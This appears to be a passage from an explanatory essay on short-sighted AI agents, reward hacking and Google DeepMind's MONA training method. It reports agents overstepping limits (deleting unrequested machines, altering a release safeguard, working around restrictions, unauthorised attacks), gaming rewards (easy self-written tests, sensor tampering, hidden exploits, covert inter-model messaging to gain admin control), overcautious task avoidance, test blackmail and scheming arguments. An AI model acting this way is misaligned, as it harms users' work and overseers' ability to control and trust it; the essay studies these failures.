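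OpenAI also replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, with another model simulating the responses of outside systems. A monitor flagged behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. In one run, Astra altered a safeguard that blocked unreviewed code from going live, because the user had asked for an emergency release. Astra wrote about being in a test more often than Sol (in 9.6% of runs against 2.8%), and this suspicion might have made it more careful. But when OpenAI left out every task where either model voiced the suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This is fairly good evidence that Astra does less damage than Sol, but it doesn't show that the penalties are the reason, because OpenAI changed Astra's training from the initial data onwards.

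### Haste, error or a guess about permission

One of the incidents from OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol is detailed enough to apply Merton's questions to it. A user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a remote server). When Sol couldn't find them where it looked, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost, and stopped after the user objected.

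Sol clearly gave priority to completing the clean-up. It could also have foreseen the harm, since it named the likely loss itself soon afterwards. OpenAI's summary doesn't make clear whether Sol had thought of this before deleting anything. Models' written reasoning can help somewhat with this question in general, because in OpenAI's tests Sol described planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did. Such descriptions show that an agent deleted something deliberately, but not that it considered what the owner would lose.

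After reading the reasoning in many flagged cases, OpenAI attributes them to both "overeagerness to complete the task" and an assumption that whatever the user hasn't clearly forbidden is allowed. Overeagerness is close to Merton's paramount interest, while the assumption about permission is a mistake about what the user wants. OpenAI also observed that the effects can be stronger when a model's instructions emphasise persistence. This is the kind of comparison needed to answer Merton's third question, since only the motivation changes, but OpenAI reports no figures for it.

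Other failures look more like plain error. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated existing work as its own, as one would expect of an agent trained in an empty workspace. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in "a handful" of cases when running with full access and no sandbox. It mishandled a variable that names a directory and wiped the user's entire home directory. OpenAI called this "an honest mistake", and it probably was, since erasing the home directory served no task. On Merton's second question, the model presumably had learned that losing those files would be harmful but failed to predict that its command would delete them. The training objective may still matter here. Checking a deletion command before running it takes time, and a completion score rewards the check only if the mistake would have spoiled the task.

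An agent that runs into a restriction has less excuse, because the restriction is a sign that somebody may object. Anthropic's October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, found that in most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI tested for the same tendency by starting its models just after a warning or an access error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%, mostly in low-stakes situations. The aim of finishing evidently had a strong influence on what the models did, and they had at least some warning. But they may have read some restrictions as technical faults to be fixed, which would again be error.

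Two experiments bear on whether better information would have stopped such behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated security exercises in which it might attack uninvolved outside parties. It attacked them in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions left open whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled this out more explicitly. Most of the misconduct therefore depended on an unclear rule, but ignorance doesn't fully explain it. In a subset of runs chosen as likely to go wrong, Astra always discussed what was in scope in its reasoning and still often went beyond it. These violations look like de Zwart's permitted outcomes, unless Astra went ahead because it had correctly guessed that the setting was simulated.

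Anthropic examined that last possibility with a different model, Claude Mythos 5. In its assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Since a clearer rule had changed Astra's behaviour a great deal, the two results together hint that agents respond more to what they have permission to do than to the damage they might cause. This is only a hint, because the evidence comes from two models in two set-ups, with only one edited transcript. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has instructed Claude to carry out an attack, and notes that the models sometimes tried to stop the task.

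### The cost of stopping too often

Any reward for avoiding harm, if large enough, can push an agent toward refusing to touch anything. Such an agent would never delete a user's work, but it would be useless. Suppose a user's edit conflicts with the task, and the agent earns 1 for finishing and a bonus if the edit survives. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Choice | Chance of finishing | Chance the edit survives | Average score, no bonus | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 5 |
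|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the edit | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Work around it carefully | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 1.50 | 4.70 |
| Stop without finishing | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Careful work scores best when the bonus for leaving the user's edit alone is between 0.25 and 3.5. With a smaller bonus, the agent scores higher by overwriting the edit, and with a larger one it does better by doing nothing. Cursor had a similar problem when Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. OpenAI doesn't report the size of its own reward for leaving edits alone.

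Developers could instead reward the agent only when it both finishes the task and leaves the edit intact. But when the agent has no safe way to finish and should stop, it would score 0 whether it stopped or destroyed the user's work, so it would have no reason to stop.

OpenAI tests models against this combined standard. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both completed the task correctly without overwriting anything at a rate of 0.44, about half their scores for avoidance alone. GPT-5.5 scored higher on avoidance but did not complete more tasks safely. When agents overwrote nothing but didn't do the task properly, they may have been too cautious, or the tasks may just have been difficult. In another test, OpenAI treats asking for confirmation as a fault, a form of task avoidance, when the request is clear and no policy requires the agent to ask.

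A more selective approach is to tell the agent when to ask. OpenAI gives its models a confirmation policy that lists the actions that need the user's approval, such as purchases and certain messages. In the office tasks, this cut Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% and its destructive actions from 2.9% to 0.0%. Sol could already avoid the destruction and needed only to know when to pause. The policy lowered Astra's rate of unintended outcomes only from 3.4% to 3.0%. These figures don't include the time users spend answering questions. Asking also requires somebody to answer. In the AI Security Institute's exercises, Astra often requested permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

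Replit's response relied less on the agent's judgement. Besides separating the databases, the company improved its rollback system and began developing a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent before it can make any. NDTV also quotes Masad as saying that one click restores a project from backup if the agent makes a mistake. An agent needs to interrupt the user less often when its mistakes are easy to reverse. It still has to ask before sending an email or making a payment, because a backup can't undo either.

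## MONA: a short horizon chosen for safety

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA* that scoring very capable agents over as long a period as possible could be dangerous, although the earlier cases might suggest doing so. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, was developed at Google DeepMind and deliberately shortens the horizon. Training optimizes only one step ahead, while an *overseer*, which can be a person or an AI system, scores each action partly by how useful it expects the action to be later.

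### Plans that nobody can check

When DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. The rules of Go determine who wins, so a plan that keeps winning must be good, even if it baffles people. Most tasks have no such rules, so if an agent earns a high score for running a business in a way that baffles its overseer, the overseer may be unable to tell whether the plan is brilliant or exploits a flaw in the scoring.

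Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which fails if nobody notices. Building a monitor into the reward can make the problem worse, because the agent may learn to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

The MONA paper divides reward hacking into two kinds. *Single-step reward hacking* means earning a high reward with one undesired action, such as a flattering reply. *Multi-step reward hacking* takes at least two steps, each necessary for the high return and none sufficient alone. For example, an agent might first write tests that are too easy and then write poor code that passes them. Multi-step plans are harder to spot because there are so many possible sequences of actions, and because an early step can undermine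 the evaluation of a later one or lead to situations that people have never seen. MONA is meant to prevent only the multi-step kind.

### The optimiser's foresight and the overseer's

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected return,

r₁ + g·r₂ + g²·r₃ + …,

where g is the discount factor. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

r₁ + a₁,

where r₁ is still the immediate reward and a₁ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next.

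In the earlier coding example, the quick patch was worth 1.00 today and 2.40 over the next four tasks, while the clean change was worth 0.95 today and 3.20 later. An overseer who predicted those later values exactly would score the two options at 3.40 and 4.15, the same totals as in ordinary training over all five tasks. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with ideal approval of this kind, MONA finds the best long-run policy.

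The two methods arrive at the 3.20 in different ways. Ordinary training runs the later tasks and adds up their rewards, so it would reinforce a trick that made the later tests pass even if nobody understood how the trick worked. In MONA, the overseer predicts how useful an action will be later, so a trick earns no extra reward unless the overseer expects it to be useful.

MONA relies on the fact that an agent with a short-horizon objective need not behave short-sightedly. If the overseer approves of each step in a sensible long plan, the agent can learn the whole plan one step at a time.

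Farquhar and colleagues support this with a theorem about incentives. They draw a diagram with arrows from each action to everything it affects, and say that the agent has an incentive to control anything on a path from the action to the agent's score. Under ordinary training, these paths include every later state and reward in the episode. Under MONA, they include only the state that the action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval. The agent therefore gains nothing in training by preparing a situation that it could exploit three steps later, but it does gain by influencing the approval, for instance by making a human rater expect a good result.

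The theorem describes what the objective rewards, which may differ from what the agent learns to pursue. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that an agent trained myopically could still learn to do its own optimising. They accept that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacking but doesn't guarantee that an agent won't attempt it.

### The test-writing experiment

In the main experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps. It first read a problem in plain English and wrote ten tests for it. A fixed copy of the same model graded each test, giving 1 point if the test was both valid and correct and 0.3 if it was only one of the two. The grader was designed to ignore whether the tests covered the whole problem. Gemini then wrote the program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 per character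 of code. The reward for writing tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program.

The researchers trained the model on 649 problems, kept another 500 for evaluation, and repeated each kind of training with ten random seeds. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards, with the grade for the tests serving as the overseer's approval. Only ordinary training also counted the program's reward towards the earlier step of writing the tests, so the experiment is a controlled test of the horizon.

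After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking its reward heavily. On a problem that asked for a function to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent's program sorted it. A program that sorted the list would have passed the ordinary agent's tests too, but it needed eight more characters, which would have reduced its reward by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on returning a constant.

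The ordinary agent received a higher measured reward in training than the MONA agent, but its programs did badly on well-made tests the researchers had held back, and the MONA agent did better on those tests.

An example with invented rewards shows how the incentive differs. Both sets of tests are correct, so they receive the same grade.

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | Credit for writing the tests, MONA |
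|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests, while MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer either easy or varied ones. If varied tests contained more mistakes, MONA would slightly favour easy ones. The MONA agent probably kept writing reasonable tests because Gemini's tests were already usually correct, if somewhat narrow, before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short horizon removes a harmful incentive, but not that an undemanding overseer can teach an agent to test well.

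The ordinary agent's tests started to cover fewer kinds of input before the training curves clearly showed any hacking. After 300 to 400 steps, both agents were writing better programs, but for a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string. The MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

Some of the set-up was artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution, which left room for training to improve its performance. Without that instruction, ordinary training still led to hacking and MONA still avoided it, but the MONA agent learned nothing new. The task also had only two steps, far fewer than agents' tasks now involve.

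The same contrast appeared in the other two environments. In a loan task, the ordinary agent's decisions came to depend on applicants' nationality, which it was supposed to ignore. The MONA agent's decisions did not, and it scored about as well as possible without that information. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, agents with long horizons tampered with a sensor so that they could push two boxes into a hole for extra reward, while the MONA agent pushed in one as intended.

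Another environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave inconclusive results. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but settled on the same competitive bidding as agents trained with MONA. A longer horizon makes multi-step hacking possible, but training doesn't always produce it.

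### Why approval has to come before the outcome

Basing approval on how an action turned out can undermine MONA's protection, even though it might seem to help the overseer judge the action. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. They had a frozen copy of the model make the final decision and used the resulting reward as the approval for the agent's first step. The agent was still trained to optimize only one step ahead, but the decisions came to depend on nationality again. The agent could no longer cooperate with its later self, but it could still influence the frozen model's decision.

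If approval depends on the outcome, anything that raises the outcome's score also raises the approval, even if the overseer doesn't understand it. Training then indirectly optimises for later outcomes again. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct approval, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer sets the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Rejects plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
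| Predicts whether it would help if the agent finished the task | Misses benefits that the overseer can't foresee |
| Asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may expect a high score without mentioning that it would come from a hack |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
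| Has the agent finish the task in reality | Becomes ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often recognise a good plan they couldn't have produced or carried out. Their main experiments used approval of this kind. They didn't measure how safety and performance change along the list, leaving that for later work.

This advice conflicts with the hindsight feedback that improved the shopping advisers. Farquhar and colleagues discuss that work and argue that, for future superhuman systems, it would be safer to collect ratings before the outcome and to deal with single-step hacking through *scalable oversight*, a family of methods that help overseers judge work they could not easily judge alone.

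The two experiments disagree less than they seem to because they concern different kinds of hacking. A shopping adviser could win a high rating within one conversation by telling the customer something false. MONA would not have prevented that, since the customer's forecast is the kind of approval it uses. Rating in hindsight was fairly safe in the shop because the adviser couldn't change whether a television had 8K resolution. It is riskier when the agent can influence the evidence about the outcome, as a coding agent can when it writes its own tests. Having the rater check the shop's product table before scoring would satisfy both groups of researchers.

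### What MONA gives up

Single-step reward hacking remains possible in every MONA environment. In the coding task, an agent could write a program that recognises each of the ten tests and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. MONA doesn't prevent this because it takes only one step, although the penalty for long programs discouraged it. For the same reason, MONA can't prevent sycophancy in a chatbot's individual replies.

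The protection therefore depends on what developers count as a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but well below the size at which a single step could do unacceptable damage. That might allow quite long steps for a weak agent, but they think the limit could be severe for a strongly superhuman one, and they don't know where it would lie.

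MONA can also reduce performance. It doesn't maximise total reward, so an agent trained with it will normally earn less than one trained the ordinary way. If the reward is accurate, earning less means performing worse. AlphaGo's 37th move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because no human overseer would have seen its value in advance.

The overseer limits the agent's foresight, but not all of its abilities. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as a human expert from every position if the approval for each action is the return the expert could expect to earn after taking it. MONA can do better because it compares all the available actions by that return, while an agent that only imitates the expert copies the expert's choice. An agent could also work much faster than its overseer, or propose a plan that the overseer would never have thought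 of but can recognise as good.

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers took approval scores from a program that already performed the task as intended, then added random errors. With accurate scores, a one-step horizon was enough. As the errors grew, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but even with large errors the researchers found a horizon at which it did well without tampering. With no approval at all, it also needed a longer horizon to do the task.

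In another version, tampering took more steps, so the agent's horizon could be longer before it began to hack. In practice, developers won't know how many steps an undiscovered hack requires, so they would have to guess cautiously.

MONA can also remove a hack that an agent has already learned, at least in a world this small. When the researchers started with an agent that always tampered with the sensor, training with MONA taught it the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed.

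Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose failures they considered detectable and of limited consequence. They advised better monitoring first. They thought MONA might be worth its drawbacks earlier in special cases where developers can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all.

### Replications and practice since 2025

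*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the grid world to test what happens when the overseer has to learn its judgement from examples. In the original team's released data, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath confirmed these figures from the data but did not repeat the full training that produced them.

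Heath then trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. These runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. Heath attributes the low success rate mainly to this limited training, and thinks longer runs might either improve performance or bring back hacking. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well or how safely learned approval works.

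*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a more specific problem with step-by-step approval. Its video-editing agent earned rewards both for its final result and for the quality of each turn, as scored by a judge. After 30 updates, the judge's scores kept rising while the results got worse. The judge favoured good habits such as inspecting the video, reasoning and reflecting, and the agent came to overuse them. It ran out of turns before finishing in 44.1% of attempts, compared with 0.3% for an agent trained only on results.

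The agent's reward included the final result, so this was not a test of MONA. But a MONA agent could fail in the same way if its overseer always preferred another inspection to finishing the edit. An overseer who looked ahead would notice that the turns were running out. The video researchers instead reduced the weight of the judge's scores to zero between updates 20 and 30, then trained on results alone. On three types of task, the agent then scored 0.568 on average, about the same as the agent trained only on results (0.559). On a fourth, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050. This remedy worked by optimising the agent for the long-term results of its actions, which MONA is designed to avoid.

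Most of the field has also turned to scoring individual steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, finds that researchers have responded to the credit assignment problem by looking for ways to score steps, nearly always without paying people to label them. One cheap method is to work out each step's score from the final outcome, but MONA rules this out. Approval under MONA can be expensive. Farquhar and colleagues suggest, for example, that developers might commission whole research projects to judge an action.

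The worry behind MONA has become less hypothetical. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that more capable models hack their rewards in more sophisticated ways. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. During training at OpenAI, models exploited an internal software system for more than two months, at first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI didn't know until the system crashed in early July 2026.

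That incident weakens the assumption that developers would detect multi-step hacking in current systems, but MONA might not have prevented the hacking. It would have kept the eventual reward from reinforcing the early steps, though an agent already inclined to cheat might have taken them anyway. Rogero reviews three other measures: tests that are harder to exploit, monitoring of models' written reasoning, and telling models during training that hacking is allowed, so that they don't learn it as disobedience. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes another remedy. It also suggests that hacking may get worse when agents can spread it over many actions, but leaves that problem to future work.

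### When the overseer is short-sighted too

Under MONA, the optimiser does not look ahead, so if the overseer also considers only immediate results, nothing in training leads the agent to account for later ones. In the coding example, an overseer who thought only about today's tests would rate the quick patch above the alternative, 1.00 to 0.95. The agent would learn to write quick patches, and later problems, however serious, would not change its training.

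The overseer doesn't need to be very far-sighted to avoid this. One who gave the four later tasks only a tenth of their true value would still favour the clean change, scoring it at 0.95 + 0.32 = 1.27 and the patch at 1.00 + 0.24 = 1.24. At a twentieth of their value, the patch would score higher, by 1.12 to 1.11. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition for scores awarded step by step. Maximising them is guaranteed to preserve the best final outcome only if every action that leads to a worse outcome scores strictly below the best action. Approval can therefore be wrong about how much an action is worth, as long as it ranks the best action first. A score based only on the latest information can fail this condition, because it may leave out earlier evidence that changes an action's value.

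Several of the earlier cases had a weak overseer of this sort. GPT-4o's users rated one reply at a time, the simulated shoppers relied on the adviser for their facts, and the score for the produce buyer's restocking decisions left out their effects on the rest of the business. None of these developers was using MONA, but all of them used a short-term judgement in place of later results.

A human overseer could also have the fault that Merton described. Someone with a quota of ratings or a release date to meet may want each step to look successful and stop considering what it will lead to. The overseer could ask the agent to explain why its action will be useful later. Farquhar and colleagues allow for this, but warn that it makes single-step hacking more likely, since the agent can then earn approval by being persuasive.

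Ordinary long-horizon training partly compensates for bad forecasts, because later failures lower the return. MONA deliberately gives that up. Developers could still compare an overseer's past forecasts with what happened and replace an overseer who was often wrong. But if they trained the overseer to predict the final score, it would learn to approve of whatever raised that score, including hacks that nobody had noticed. They would need to judge outcomes by a standard that the agent couldn't influence, such as the tests that Farquhar and colleagues withheld from their agent.

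## Whether more capable models are less short-sighted

An agent may neglect a later consequence because it failed to predict it, or because the prediction didn't affect what it did. More capable models should fail to predict consequences less often. Researchers disagree about whether they are also less likely to ignore the consequences they do predict, and the evidence from successive generations of models is mixed.

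### The argument that the fault will persist

If a training objective leaves out later consequences, a more capable agent will predict them better but gain nothing in training by acting on the prediction. Acting on it also tends to have drawbacks, such as time spent checking a command or a slightly riskier change to the code. The more closely training fits the agent to its objective, the more thoroughly it should remove behavior with these drawbacks. On this argument, a very capable agent could foresee next month's problems in detail and still cause them.

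In the produce simulation, even the leading models that Bansal and colleagues tested often wrote down a problem without acting on it. This gives some support to the idea that models can have foresight and not use it. But nobody outside the companies that trained these models knows what the training rewarded.

Better evidence comes from experiments that kept training one model on one flawed score. The shopping advisers' customers did worse as training on immediate ratings continued, and Gemini began to write easy tests for itself only after a few hundred steps. These results show that optimising a bad objective further does more damage, but they provide little evidence about whether a more capable model would do worse than a less capable one after the same training.

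Greater skill can even weaken the pressure toward short-sighted choices. In the earlier coding example, training on today's tests alone favoured the quick patch because the clean change failed one time in twenty. A more capable agent might pass with the clean change 99.9% of the time, which would cut the chance of at least one failure in eight clean attempts from 34% to 0.8%. The two approaches would then earn almost the same reward in training, and the agent's existing habits would determine which one it used.

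But developers stop training a model on tasks it nearly always passes, because it has little left to learn from them. They move to harder tasks, where careful work is again more likely to fail than a shortcut. Each generation of models may therefore face the same pressure to take shortcuts, but on harder tasks. Greater capability helps most when it gives a model a harmless way to score well, as it did for the larger models that learned to satisfy simulated therapy patients by asking them questions.

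### Why foresight might carry over

One reason for optimism is that a modern agent has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing before it is trained to raise a score. That writing includes advice about maintenance, warnings about hasty decisions and accounts of their consequences. The agent may keep the habits it learned there if later training never penalises them.

Pretraining doesn't reliably make models prudent, though, because a model may imitate the reckless characters in human writing as well as the careful people. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary chats in which they used no tools. The researchers concluded that in a situation this training didn't cover,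 Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, where many stories depict AIs behaving badly.

Capable models also follow instructions, so a user can ask them to consider the future. This has had mixed results with code. The quality prompts that Orlanski and colleagues tried made the agents' code cleaner at the start but did not slow its later decline, and the agents solved 2.3 percentage points fewer checkpoints on average. Users also have to think of asking, which is hardest when they overlook the same future problems as the agent.

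Longer training tasks are a more direct remedy because they bring some later consequences inside the episode. If an agent has to work on one program for six hours, a poor decision in the first hour can make it lose the reward. But a longer task doesn't address harm that never affects the agent before the episode ends, as with the user's deleted notes.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

Training an agent on a short-horizon objective doesn't necessarily give it short-horizon goals. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example of a related mismatch, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Both aims had the same results during training, so the reward couldn't distinguish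 between them.

An agent can fail to learn a time limit in the same way. Suppose training rewards an agent for keeping a website online until the session ends. The agent might come to want the site online during the session, or to want it online with no time limit. Both goals earn full reward as long as the agent never sacrifices uptime during the session for uptime afterward.

Joe Carlsmith examined this possibility in *Scheming AIs*. He calls an aim of the second sort a *beyond-episode goal* and describes two ways a model might acquire one. The goal might arise on its own, because goals have no time limit by default and a model would have to learn the limit. Or training might produce the goal because it makes the model score well. A model that has goals for the distant future, and understands that training could alter them, has a reason to earn high rewards now so that those goals survive.

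However, there is a good argument that training discourages goals that extend beyond the episode. When such a goal conflicts with reward, a model that gives up reward to pursue it scores worse than one that doesn't. Carlsmith accepts this, but notes that the pressure disappears once the model treats a high score as a means to its long-term goal. He put the chance of scheming, in which a model performs well in training in order to gain power later, at about 25% if developers train capable, goal-directed models by ordinary methods. He based this estimate on careful judgment rather than an experiment.

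Such a model would be far-sighted, but that would not make it safer, because it could care about the distant future without caring what happens to the user in it. This is why MONA was designed to remove the incentive for long-range plans that nobody understands.

Agents can also learn to improve later results that their stated objective ignores. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Their agents played a kind of prisoner's dilemma against their own later selves, in which a selfish action raised the present reward and lowered the next one. The discount factor was 0, meaning future rewards didn't count, so the agents should always have been selfish. But when the researchers added population-based training, which trains several copies at once and periodically replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger,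 agents could learn to cooperate with their future selves.

Suppose a selfish action earns a reward of 1 now, while a cooperative action earns nothing now but adds 2 to the next reward. The selfish action earns 1 more at any given step, but over many steps a copy that always cooperates averages about 2 per step and one that is always selfish averages 1. Step-by-step training therefore favours selfishness, while the periodic comparison of copies favours cooperation, and the effect of the comparison can be stronger. One of the researchers' remedies was to move the learners between environments, so that a learner did not inherit the results of its own earlier actions.

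Companies run a similar outer loop whenever they train a chatbot on single answers and then launch the version that brings the most users back. The whole process can then have a longer horizon than the reward does, perhaps without anyone having chosen it. A longer horizon isn't necessarily better, since the GPT-4o update also did well at bringing users back each day.

In August 2026, Anthropic published *training a misaligned reward seeker*, a large test of whether a model pursues goals beyond the episode. Its researchers trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of Claude Opus, on 80 real training environments that they knew an agent could cheat. In simulated evaluations, Hacker-Opus carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. It pursued reward within the episode, but the researchers found no evidence that it sought reward beyond it or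 tried to preserve itself.

Hacker-Opus could carry out long sequences of harmful actions in pursuit of a near goal, so a model can be good at planning without being concerned about the future. It is also some evidence that heavy training on short-horizon rewards does not readily produce long-range aims. But it is a single model, and a model with long-range aims would have reason to hide them from an evaluation, so the evidence that Hacker-Opus lacks such aims is weaker than the evidence that it can carry out long sequences of harmful actions.

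Højmark and colleagues' method of giving a model contrasting beliefs could be applied to the same question. Researchers might lead one copy of a model to believe that graders will look at its work when the session ends, and another copy to believe that they will return to it six months later. If the second copy wrote more maintainable code, the first was evidently able to do the same but planned only as far ahead as it expected graders to look.

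### Code quality from one generation to the next

SlopCodeBench, in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, allows a rough comparison of model generations. It measures erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in already complex functions, and higher erosion is worse. The current leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, lists 34 runs, including models that came out after the paper. The leaderboard uses the same erosion formula as the paper, and the scores agree for the models that appear in both, so old and new figures are comparable.

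The table also gives the share of the 196 checkpoints at which the agent passed that checkpoint's own tests, and the share at which it also met all earlier requirements. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons while it works.

| Model | Effort | Erosion | Passed the checkpoint's own tests | Met earlier requirements too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 0.70 | 17.3% | 9.2% |
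| Claude Opus 4.6 | High | 0.75 | 20.9% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 0.76 | 20.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 0.70 | 29.6% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Extra high | 0.50 | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | High | 0.73 | 21.9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 0.49 | 28.1% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 0.66 | 32.1% | 14.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Extra high | 0.75 | 28.1% | 13.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 0.70 | 29.1% | 14.8% |
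| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 0.56 | 31.6% | 16.3% |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, Anthropic's models passed somewhat more of the new tests, while erosion rose by 0.06. That rise could easily be chance, because erosion varies by 0.15 to 0.20 within a model's results and there are only 36 problems. Erosion in OpenAI's models fell from 0.73 to 0.49 over roughly the same period, which is too large a drop to dismiss as chance. Both developers' models were improving at the immediate task, so capability alone can't explain why their erosion results differed.

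The newer models reverse the pattern. Opus 5.5 has lower erosion than Opus 4.7 at both of its effort settings, while GPT-6 Astra has higher erosion than GPT-5.5 at both of its settings. High effort lies between medium and extra high, so effort probably doesn't explain either difference. GPT-6 Sol had higher erosion than GPT-5.6 Sol at the same setting (0.75 against 0.66). At medium effort, GPT-6.1 Sol had lower erosion than GPT-6 Sol (0.70 against 0.79).

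Reasoning effort may matter more than a model's generation. Opus 5.5 wrote much less eroded code at extra-high effort than at medium, using the same version of Anthropic's coding software. However, each checkpoint cost $4.17 instead of $0.99, and it solved slightly fewer of them. If the extra reasoning caused the difference, the model could already write better-organised code and did so when it reasoned more. GPT-6 Sol improved much less with the same change, with erosion falling only from 0.79 to 0.75.

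The leaderboard doesn't show which prompt each model received, which makes all these comparisons less secure. It has three rows for GPT-5.4 with identical listed settings, with erosion scores of 0.28, 0.39 and 0.51. The last row matches the paper's plain-prompt run, so the other two probably used the prompts that asked for better code. A difference in prompts could therefore produce a gap as large as the one between Opus 5.5's two effort settings.

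Verbosity, the share of redundant or duplicated lines, is harder to compare. The paper looked for 137 wasteful patterns and the leaderboard describes 341, yet the older models' scores have not changed. Astra's verbosity at extra-high effort is 0.16, half of GPT-5.5's 0.32. A longer list of patterns should catch more lines, so this improvement is probably real. Astra seems to write less redundant code than GPT-5.5 but to put more of its logic into a few large functions.

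Erosion is a doubtful guide to later trouble, since Pan and colleagues found that broken behaviour did more harm than untidy code. The last two columns of the table measure broken behaviour more directly. Opus 4.5 passed the new tests at 34 checkpoints and met all the earlier requirements at 18 of them. The figures were 58 and 28 for Opus 5.5 at medium effort, and 62 and 32 for Astra at extra-high effort. The newer models passed the new tests at many more checkpoints, but like Opus 4.5, they met all the earlier requirements at only about half of them.

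This proportion is a crude measure because a requirement that an agent misses once counts against every later checkpoint until the agent fixes it. The proportion therefore reflects both damage to working features and failures present from the start. Still, if newer models were much better at preserving earlier work, it should have risen.

### Cheating and flattery

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary.

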